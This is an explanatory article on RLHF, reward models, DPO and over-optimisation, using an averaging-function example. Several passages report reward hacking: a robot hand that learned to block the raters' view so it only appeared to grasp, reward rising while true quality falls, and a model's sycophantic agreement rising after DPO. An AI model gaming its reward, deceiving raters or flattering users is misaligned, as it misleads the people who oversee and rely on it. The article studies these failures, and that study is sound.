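# Reinforcement learning from human feedback compared with richer human and environmental feedback

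## What kinds of feedback can a model learn from?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour, rather than on a measure of success that an engineer specifies in advance. For language models, the judgment is usually a choice in which a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. People can also teach by demonstrating a task, correcting a draft, explaining something, or asking a question in return. Other feedback comes from the environment, such as when a program crashes or a chess game ends in a loss. Researchers have trained models on all of these kinds of feedback, which differ in how much information they provide and who has to supply it.

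### How training continues after pretraining

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next.

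A pretrained model continues text, and a plausible continuation may not be a useful answer. Calvin University's *Training Pipeline*, a set of course slides, lists four continuations of a question about the capital of France: a multiple-choice list of cities, three questions about other capitals, the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" and the word "Paris". All four could follow such a question on the web. The person in the example picks the full sentence, and further training should make continuations like it more likely.

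Developers call this further training "post-training", and it has two basic forms. In supervised fine-tuning, they take a finished answer and raise its probability token by token, much as in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer gets a numerical score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

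The model in training is the *policy*: a rule that gives each possible output $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ for a given input $x$. One complete attempt by the policy at a task is a *rollout*. The number that says how good the rollout was is the *reward*, $r(x, y)$. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average reward:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x, y)\right]$$

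Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduces reinforcement learning with the example of a thermostat. It first switches the heater on and off at random, then learns over many trials to heat whenever the room is below 70°F, because that brings more reward. The thermostat can collect a reward at every step, but a chat model in the usual RLHF set-up gets a single number for its whole answer. The chat model's rollout consists of one prompt and one answer. When a model works as an agent, running programs or looking things up, the rollout also includes its tool calls and their results.

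The numerical reward can come from a *reward model*, a second model that learns from human judgments to predict the reward of outputs that no person has judged. It can also come from an automatic check, such as a unit test or a known answer, which gives a *verifiable reward*. Real recipes combine sources of feedback. Lambert describes Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, in which the model first learns to imitate about a million finished answers, mostly the output of other models. It then learns from about a million preference pairs, and finally from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts.

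### One answer and nine kinds of feedback

Suppose a user asks a model for a Python function that averages a list of numbers, and the model writes this:

```python
def average(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

The function correctly returns 5 for the list 2, 4, 9, but crashes on an empty list because it divides zero by zero. Some of the user's lists of daily readings are empty, and for those the user wanted the function to return `None`, Python's value for an empty result.

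| Kind of feedback | What it contains for this answer |
|---|---|
| Comparison | "The other answer is better", where the other answer returns `None` for an empty list |
| Score | 2 out of 5 |
| Marked line | A highlight on the line that begins with `return` |
| Edit | The model's own code with a new line above `return`: `if not numbers: return None` |
| Demonstration | A complete averaging function that the user writes from scratch |
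| Written comment | "Some of my lists are empty. Return `None` for those." |
| Teacher's follow-up question | "What is `len(numbers)` when the list has nothing in it?" |
| Failed test | `average([])`: failed |
| Error message | `ZeroDivisionError: division by zero`, with a line number |

The comparison and the score contain nothing about empty lists. The user who gives 2 out of 5 knows the reason, but the model doesn't receive it. *Richer feedback* contains more than which output is better or whether it passed: where the fault lies, why it is a fault, or what to do instead.

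An edit and a demonstration can end in exactly the same code, but *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) distinguishes them by their starting point. A demonstration is an example of good behaviour, independent of any attempt by the learner. An edit, or *correction*, is a change that improves a particular attempt.

The follow-up question is an example of *interactive teaching*, in which a teacher watches the learner and adapts to its current mistakes. The question is of little use unless someone reads the reply. For example, the model might answer "zero" and add a check that returns 0 for an empty list. This stops the crash, but the result still isn't what the user wanted, so the teacher needs another turn.

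### Three ways to divide the list

People can use feedback to judge, instruct or describe. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023), which presents a software tool for collecting several kinds of human feedback in one interface, sorts feedback by these intentions and adds a class for unintentional reactions, such as a glance. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) keeps this division and illustrates it with a household robot. The owner can express dislike of how the robot cleaned some furniture (a judgment), tell it to use a different cleaner (an instruction), or state that wooden surfaces of this type always need a special cleaner (a description). The description also applies to furniture the robot has not cleaned yet.

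In the averaging example, the comparison, the score and the failed test are judgments, while the edit and the demonstration are instructions. The error message is a description of what went wrong, if we can extend a classification of human intentions to a program, which has none. The written comment is harder to classify because it can be any of the three. "Return `None` for those" is an instruction about one function. "In my data, no readings means no result" is a description that would also apply if the user later asked for a function to compute the median.

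Written feedback can also contain little information. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), a study of training on written feedback for reasoning problems, distinguishes three levels of critique. The simplest contains only the sentence "The generated solution is incorrect," which gives the model the same information as a failed test. A fuller critique adds the correct answer. The most detailed goes through the solution step by step before giving a verdict.

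Feedback can also apply to a whole output or to part of it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off. Judging a whole episode gives the person more context but leaves the problem of *credit assignment*, working out which parts of the episode caused its good or bad result. Feedback on single steps is much easier to learn from but often tedious to give. If an averaging function gets a score of 2 out of 5 as a whole, the score doesn't show that the mistake is in the division and that the name and the addition are fine.

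The marked line narrows the search, but it is correct for every list except the empty one. The function needs a check for an empty list above that line. The line number in the error message has the same weakness, because it only shows where the program stopped. In a large program, the missing check may belong in a different file.

The remaining division is between feedback from a person and *environmental feedback*, which is what the world or a program returns after an action. A script that calls `average([])` will expose the crash every time, for any number of candidate functions, without anyone having to read the code. But the crash doesn't show what the function should return. Python's statistics module raises an error for the mean of an empty list, while the numerical library NumPy returns "not a number" with a warning. Both are defensible, and only the user can tell the model that they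 want `None` instead.

A user's preference can be written into a test. If the user wants a function to return `None` and the test requires that result, a program can enforce the preference from then on without asking the user again. But if the test requires only that the function does not crash, a version that returns 0 passes and the user is still dissatisfied.

Feedback can also come from other models. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) lists human users, reward models that write out an assessment, and tool outputs as the sources of verbal feedback for language models. A model reviewing the averaging function could well notice the division by zero, but it could only guess about `None` unless the user's request or earlier comments gave it a hint.

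### Where the published taxonomies disagree

Researchers have classified human feedback in several ways, and their classifications are a useful check on the nine rows. In the broadest, from 2024, Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers and described feedback along nine dimensions, including intent, whether the person offers the feedback or answers a query, whether it concerns one behaviour or a relation between several, and how long a stretch of behaviour it covers. They then placed 14 established types of feedback on these dimensions. The types include comparisons, scores, corrections and demonstrations, but not a teacher's question. The closest match for that is the dimension for who starts the exchange.

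Researchers classify edits differently. In the 2024 framework, a correction is relative feedback because it refers to the behaviour it corrects. Kaufmann and colleagues classify it as feedback on a single attempt, but allow that it could be read as a comparison between the improved version and the original. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats it as a comparison. The choice matters because, as a comparison, the user's edit is also evidence that the crashing function was worse, and a method that treats the edit as a plain demonstration discards that evidence.

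Metz and colleagues list demonstrations alongside the other types of feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues leave them out of their main classes because their survey covers only feedback that people give interactively while the model learns. They treat demonstrations mainly as a way to start training.

Classifications of feedback disagree about written comments. Kaufmann and colleagues give natural language a class of its own and call it explicit, because the person writes it in order to give feedback. The 2024 framework files it under implicit feedback, next to gestures, because a computer needs a further model to turn a sentence into a value. Both reasons apply to a comment such as "Return `None` for those." The two classifications differ because Kaufmann and colleagues use "explicit" to describe the person's intent, while the framework uses it for feedback that a computer can use directly.

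The class of the marked line depends on what the highlight means. If it means "this is bad", it is a judgment on one step. If it means "look here", it is closer to what Kaufmann and colleagues call importance feedback, which can train a reward model only when combined with other feedback, such as a score.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, draw no line between judging, instructing and describing. They treat every piece of human feedback as a choice $c$ from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$, and model the probability of that choice as

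$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta \, r(\psi(c')))}$$

Here $r$ is the reward the person has in mind, and $\psi$ maps an option to the behaviour it stands for. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When $\beta$ is zero the choice is random, and when it is large the person picks the best option almost every time. In a comparison, the options are the two functions on the screen. In a demonstration, they are all the functions the user could have written. A comment stands for every program that fits it, and the model of choice helps identify which of those programs the user probably meant. For example, "Don't crash on an empty list" fits a function that returns `None` for every list, but the user probably didn't mean that, because a user who wanted such a function would have asked for it.

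This formalism gives one reason to expect a model to learn more from richer feedback. In the small grid world that Jeon and colleagues use as an illustration, a demonstration rules out more possible rewards than a comparison does, because the person passed over so many other paths. But they also note that nobody observes the options behind a demonstration, so the learner's assumption about them may be wrong. For example, a user who writes a function that returns `None` may never have considered raising an error, so it would be a mistake to infer that the user rejected that design.

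These classifications cover human feedback, so none of them has a class for failed tests or error messages. The 2024 framework mentions signals from the environment only as something that may accompany human feedback. The list of nine therefore needs to include both human and environmental feedback.

The kind of feedback someone gives is also separate from the form in which it reaches the model. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) arranges training methods by how much of a critique they preserve, from those that train on the full text to those that reduce it to a single number. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* points out that when a reward model writes out an assessment, training typically discards the text and keeps only the final score. The user's remark about empty lists can likewise enter training as only a score of 2 out of 5.

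## How does RLHF turn comparative ratings into a trained model?

In standard RLHF, the developer first fits a reward model to people's choices between answers, then trains the policy on the reward model's scores.

### From choices to scores

The procedure usually starts with a language model that has already learned from demonstrations. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, picking each token at random according to its probabilities, so the answers usually differ. A rater chooses the answer they prefer, and the developer stores the prompt $x$ with the preferred answer $y_w$ and the other answer $y_l$. The subscripts stand for "win" and "lose".

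The reward model is usually a copy of the starting model with a different last layer. It reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, the reward, instead of probabilities for the next token. To train it on choices, developers need a formula that turns two rewards into the probability of a choice. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(r_B - r_A)}$$

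Here $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are their rewards. The probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and approaches 100% as $r_A - r_B$ grows. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The formula is also a special case of Jeon and colleagues' choice formula, with two options and a reliability $\beta$ of 1.

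Version A of the averaging function returns `None` for an empty list, and version B crashes. If a half-trained reward model gives A a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.2, the gap is 1, so the model predicts that a rater will pick A with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%.

The loss is a number that training tries to make small. For one comparison, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice:

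$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y_w \succ y_l)$$

| Rater's choice | Loss | Change in A's reward | Change in B's reward | New prediction for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.31 | +0.027 | −0.027 | 74% |
| B | 1.31 | −0.073 | +0.073 | 70% |

The table assumes a step size of 0.1 and treats the two rewards as numbers that training can adjust directly. Each change equals the step size times the probability that the model gave to the option the rater did not choose. The model gave B the lower probability, so the rewards change more when the rater chooses B.

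If many raters judge this pair and 73% of them pick A, the frequent small moves in A's favour and the rarer large moves against it cancel out, and the gap stays at 1. The gap between two rewards therefore comes to represent how often raters prefer one answer to the other. If every rater picks A, the rewards keep moving apart for as long as training continues. Christiano and colleagues limited this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted chance of either answer being picked at 95%. They assumed this because people still make occasional mistakes when one option is obviously better.

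Training a real reward model adjusts parameters that affect all its outputs, rather than a separate number for each answer. A rater's choice between these two functions therefore also changes the rewards of other functions, including ones no rater has seen. The developer hopes the model learns to reward something like "handles empty lists" rather than "has more lines".

Only the gap between two rewards affects the prediction, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing. A reward of 1.2 therefore means little by itself, and developers have to choose a zero point. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set it so that the demonstrations their raters wrote had an average reward of zero.

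Raters can also rank several answers at once. Ouyang and colleagues had them rank between four and nine answers to a prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, so a large number of pairs can overstate how much independent judgment went into a dataset. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted in one pass, fitting those examples at the expense of new ones. The overfitting stopped when they processed all the pairs from a prompt together.

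### Training the policy on the scores

The next step is reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores, which requires prompts but no further labels. The early language-model experiments used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO estimates the expected score for a prompt, then makes an answer more probable if it scores above the estimate and less probable if it scores below. It also limits the size of each change.

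Without some restraint, the policy could drift towards answers unlike any that raters have compared, where the reward model's scores mean little. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The logarithm is zero when the policy and the starting model give an answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy makes the answer more probable. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In this formula, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to a rater's reliability.

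Small changes in token probabilities add up over a long answer. Suppose the policy makes each token of a 100-token answer 10% more probable than the starting model did. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the whole answer is then about 9.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.95, which reduces a reward of 1.2 to 0.25.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model saw in training, and it makes the policy less likely to settle on a single way of answering.

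The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. If the starting model writes function A half the time and function B half the time, then with $\beta = 1$ the best policy writes A 73% of the time, which is how often raters prefer it. With $\beta = 0.5$ it writes A 88% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ more than 99.99%. A weak penalty can therefore make the policy write A almost every time, even though about a quarter of raters prefer B.

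Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged the formula for the best policy to put the reward on one side. The reward then equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a comparison have the same prompt, so this term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a Bradley–Terry prediction that uses only the probabilities of the policy and the starting model, and the loss for one comparison becomes

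$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training on this loss makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other one, with the largest changes for pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. The policy doesn't have to write any answers during training, which makes DPO much cheaper to run. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as effective as PPO.

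### The early experiments

The early experiments that established RLHF are still useful evidence, even though their models were far weaker than current ones, because they tested human comparisons more or less on their own, whereas most later recipes mix many kinds of training data.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. Raters watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and usually picked the better one within five seconds. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots nearly matched agents trained on the real reward function. With 5,500 comparisons per game, some Atari agents matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning, but the one that played Qbert never got past the first level. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task that had no reward function, with 900 comparisons that they made in less than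 an hour.

By 2020, Stiennon and colleagues had applied RLHF to language, collecting 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the posters' summaries.

OpenAI applied the procedure to general requests with InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for some of the roughly 13,000 prompts in the supervised stage and ranked answers to 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used another 31,000 prompts, which had no human labels, only for reinforcement learning. Raters preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

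### How much current training still uses human comparisons

InstructGPT's rewards came entirely from a model of human choices, which is no longer typical. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards a standard stage of post-training. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer, and a language model checks the answer against each one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that automatic checks mostly cover mathematics and code, while rubrics extend training to tasks where an answer isn't simply right or wrong.

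Technical reports describe training stages and data sources but generally don't give a percentage for the role of human comparisons. The best available way to judge that role is to look at which stages use them.

NVIDIA's recipes still include a separate stage for learning from human judgments. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning in many environments, and RLHF. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the main reinforcement learning stage uses 21 environments, from mathematics to tool use, and a separate stage covers software engineering. RLHF comes afterwards, to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with users. Its reward model is a large language model trained on two public collections of human preferences and some newer ones. This reward model also supplies part of the reward during the main stage, so human comparisons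 affect training before RLHF begins.

The next version, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), uses RLHF as the main method for training an "alignment teacher", a model specialised in chat and human preferences. The training data includes newly collected preferences. The reward model compares each of the policy's answers with a fixed answer from another open model, Gemma 4 31B, and averages its scores over several criteria.

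DeepSeek has gone further in replacing human labels. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), rules and test cases supply the reward for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, the developers dropped the conventional reward model, which needs extensive human annotation. Instead, the policy grades answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answering. The report claims better results from only a "minimal set" of human annotations but does not give the set's size.

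Some recipes use comparisons labelled by heuristics or models instead of people. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists the pairs used in Olmo 3's DPO stage. A heuristic labelled 125,000 of them by treating a stronger model's answer as better than a weaker model's. GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000, and the remaining 10,000 are multi-turn conversations built from synthetic data.

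Comparisons can improve a model even when the preferred answers are too weak to imitate, because the difference between a better and a worse answer shows which way to improve. This benefit has little to do with human raters. When the Olmo 3 developers fine-tuned their model directly on the preferred answers, its scores fell on every evaluation, but training with DPO on the same pairs raised them.

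Replacing human ratings with machine-made preference pairs did not remove unwanted side effects. The sycophancy study found that Olmo-3-7B agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after DPO as before, and that the last training stage didn't undo this. Human raters' taste for flattery can't directly explain the increase, because the pairs were machine-made.

A recipe labeled "RLHF" can also contain little new human feedback. *Rufus-Air* (2026) has an RLHF stage that collects no new labels and takes its rewards from a publicly available reward model. It uses the prompts from a well-known human preference dataset but ignores the preferences themselves. It uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO because a fixed set of pairs can't provide rewards for the policy's own current answers.

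The use of human comparisons in these recipes therefore ranges from a separate training stage to no new labels, and no recipe uses them as its only source of reward. All of these models have published weights. Companies that keep their strongest models closed may rely more on human raters, since they have many users and can afford to pay for labels.

### Where the method works and where it fails

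RLHF is useful when people can recognise a good result but can't write down what makes it good. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) gives the example of tuning a car's suspension. Passengers can say which ride is more comfortable, but an engineer would struggle to write comfort as a formula.

Summaries are a similar case. Researchers had long scored them with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with raters about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained by imitation. On summaries from their RLHF model, ROUGE agreed with raters no more often than chance, while the reward model still agreed 62% of the time.

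Written criteria predict human preferences better when they are specific to the request. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) tested how well rubrics predict which of two research reports people prefer. A general rubric written by people performed close to chance. Rubrics that a model wrote for each request were right about 65% of the time if the model had trained on human preferences, and about 61% if it had trained on another model's judgments. More of the goal can sometimes be written down than it first appears, though human comparisons still helped to find the right criteria.

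Raters who compare outputs still need to be told what the goal is. In earlier work that Stiennon and colleagues cite, the labellers and researchers had different ideas of what was being judged, and the model learned to write summaries that the labellers rated highly and the researchers didn't. Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving labellers detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. Even then, the model reflects the preferences of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT learned the preferences of their labellers and researchers, and don't claim that it learned human values in general.

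Judging is also often easier than producing. A person can recognise a backflip on video, for example, but would find it very hard to control the robot's joints well enough to demonstrate one. The advantage disappears when a good judgment takes as much skill or effort as the task itself. Christiano and colleagues suspected that the Qbert agent failed because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. In the averaging example, a rater who tries both functions only on the list 2, 4, 9 will get the correct answer from both. To tell which function is right, the rater has to think of trying the empty list, which is most of the work of fixing the other one.

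If people can judge what they can't produce, a policy may become better at a task than its raters. The backflipping robot supports this, at least for a physical skill. The evidence from language is weaker than it looks. After a correction for length, the larger summarisation model of Stiennon and colleagues beat the human summaries about 65% of the time, but those summaries were written casually by Reddit users, not by the raters. The researchers note that they couldn't afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations for comparison. Their result therefore doesn't show that the policy wrote better summaries than its raters could have with care. Ouyang and colleagues mainly compared models with one another, which leaves the same question open.

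There is also a limit to how far a policy can surpass its raters. Once they can no longer tell which of two answers is better, their choices become close to random, and the reward model can learn nothing more from them. Until then, the policy can improve by producing its best answers more consistently or by combining strengths that raters recognised in different answers.

The last advantage of a reward model is that it can learn from a limited set of labels and then score many rollouts. Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment, and estimated that the reward model reduced the human interaction needed by a factor of about a thousand. The learned judgments also generalized to new raters. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the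 held-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had trained on.

Additional labels of the same kind help less and less. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 adds only a little over 3 points.

A reward model's errors also affect all those rollouts. The reward model for summaries, for example, was biased towards length. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76% of the time. If training optimises hard enough against a reward model with such errors, the reward keeps rising while true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

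The policy also changes as it trains, so old labels gradually stop covering what it does. Christiano and colleagues showed this by collecting simulated comparisons only at the start of training. In Pong, some of the resulting agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. The usual remedy is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's outputs, so labelling has to continue for as long as the policy keeps changing.

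## What does a comparative rating leave out?

When a rater picks one of two answers, the choice shows which answer they preferred, but not how strongly or why, or which part of the losing answer was at fault. Faults the rater overlooked have no effect on the choice.

### How much information a choice carries

Information theory measures a message by the uncertainty it removes, and one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. A rater's choice between two outputs can carry at most one bit. It carries the full bit when each output is equally likely to be the better one beforehand and the rater is always right.

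A rater who picks the better output only 75% of the time leaves the learner with some doubt. Entropy measures the doubt that remains:

$$H(0.75) = -0.75 \log_2 0.75 - 0.25 \log_2 0.25 \approx 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

The choice therefore carries about $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$ bits. The learner needs more than five such choices to match the information in one choice by a rater who is always right.

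Ranking several answers can give more information than choosing the better of two, which gives at most one bit. Four answers have 24 possible orders, so a full ranking carries up to $\log_2 24$, or about 4.6 bits. The ranking includes six pairwise comparisons, but it carries less than six bits because some comparisons follow from others. For example, if a rater puts A above B and B above C, then A must be above C.

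InstructGPT's developers split their rankings into pairs. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares this method with fitting the ranking as a whole. Its model treats a ranking as a series of choices. Given four answers, the rater picks the best, then the best of the remaining three, and so on. With enough data both methods find the right reward, but fitting the whole ranking gives more precise estimates from the same large dataset. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which is much simpler than a real reward model.

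Feedback is useful to the extent that it narrows down what the user wants, and the number of bits doesn't measure this. A user's written comment may take hundreds of bits to store, but many of those bits only record the wording.

### One choice, several explanations

In the averaging example, the user prefers this version to the original two lines:

```python
def average(numbers):
    if not numbers:
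        return None
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

The user's reason is that it returns `None` for an empty list. But someone who only wanted to avoid crashes would have made the same choice, and so would someone who likes longer code. These explanations disagree about other functions:

| New function | Returns `None` | Avoids the crash | Has more lines than the original |
|---|---|---|---|
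| Checks for an empty list and returns 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Handles the empty list within the original `return` line and returns `None` | Yes | Yes | No |
| The original code with two lines of comments | No | No | Yes |

A second comparison can help. If the user also prefers the compact version to the one that returns 0, length is no longer a good explanation. But each comparison rules out only some of the possibilities. The learner needs three bits to identify one of eight equally likely explanations, which takes at least three choices from a perfect rater and about 16 from one who is right 75% of the time, even if the developer picks the most informative pair each time. A user who writes "Some of my lists are empty. Return `None` for those" rules out most of the alternatives at once.

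More comparisons don't reveal why raters prefer one answer to another when the rival explanations all predict the same choices. If every function in the dataset that handles empty lists is also longer than the one it is compared with, a reward for length fits the choices as well as a reward for correctness. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that different reward models can fit the same feedback even with unlimited data.

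Casper and colleagues also show why the strength of a preference matters. In their example, type A actions are worth 1 and type B actions are worth 10. Raters always value A correctly, but in 60% of cases they overlook B's value and judge it to be worth 0. They therefore pick A in 60% of comparisons, although even their own estimates of B average 4.

Less consistent raters would convey more information here. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater picks A over an apparently worthless B only 73% of the time, but almost never picks A over a B worth 10, so B now wins 56% of all comparisons. People make fewer mistakes when the gap in value is larger, so the frequency of their mistakes reveals the size of the gap. This stops working when the gaps are so large that people almost never make mistakes. If every value in the example were ten times larger, A would win 60% of the time again.

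Mistakes can also be hard to distinguish from disagreement. If 73% of choices favour the function that returns `None`, every rater may have the same mild preference for it, or 73% of raters may need `None` while the rest need an error message. Casper and colleagues note that current methods treat differences between raters as noise, so the majority's preference prevails.

A rater can only judge what they see. Casper and colleagues describe a robot hand trained with human feedback on two-dimensional images to grasp an object. It learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of towards the object, because the raters couldn't tell the difference. More time doesn't always help. In a study they cite, people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

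### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while true quality falls, is hard to measure because researchers need to know the true quality of a very large number of answers, and human ratings on that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised against each smaller model and tracked how the gold model scored the resulting answers.

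They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest reward. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$\alpha$ sets how fast true quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Both differ between the two methods. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. At twice that distance, the selected answers are no better than a random answer from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

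Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference, while collecting four times as many helped substantially. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve of gold score against distance from the initial policy, but did not improve the score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result for the KL penalty may depend on their training settings.

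Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that, like DPO, train the policy directly on preferences. It used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality, and the results fit well to the same curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for answer length did not remove the effect.

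In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and the models trained on them had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The best gold score that best-of-$n$ sampling could reach with each dataset grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. On a pure curve of this kind, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest model, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse. The pattern also held when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

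The theory behind the curve treats the quality of each answer as an independent random draw from a normal distribution. Judging some answers then gives no information about the others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best answer that raters have already judged. The quality of the best of $m$ draws grows only as about $\sqrt{\log m}$.

The proof would also hold if raters gave each answer an exact score, so the ceiling doesn't depend on how little information a comparison contains. Feedback can raise the ceiling only if it also applies to answers that no one has judged, as a stated reason can. Real reward models generalise to new answers, so the assumption of independence is too strict, but the measured curve still had the predicted shape.

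Developers can reduce over-optimisation without collecting richer feedback. Zhu and colleagues show that a policy which always picks the answer with the highest fitted reward can fail however much data there is. An answer that rarely appears in comparisons may get a high reward by luck, and the policy will then pick it. They propose pessimism, which means lowering the reward of answers that the data covers poorly. They prove that the policy then approaches the best one as the data grows, as long as the comparisons cover the best policy's answers well enough. The proof again assumes a simple, linear reward.

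### Agreement and persuasion

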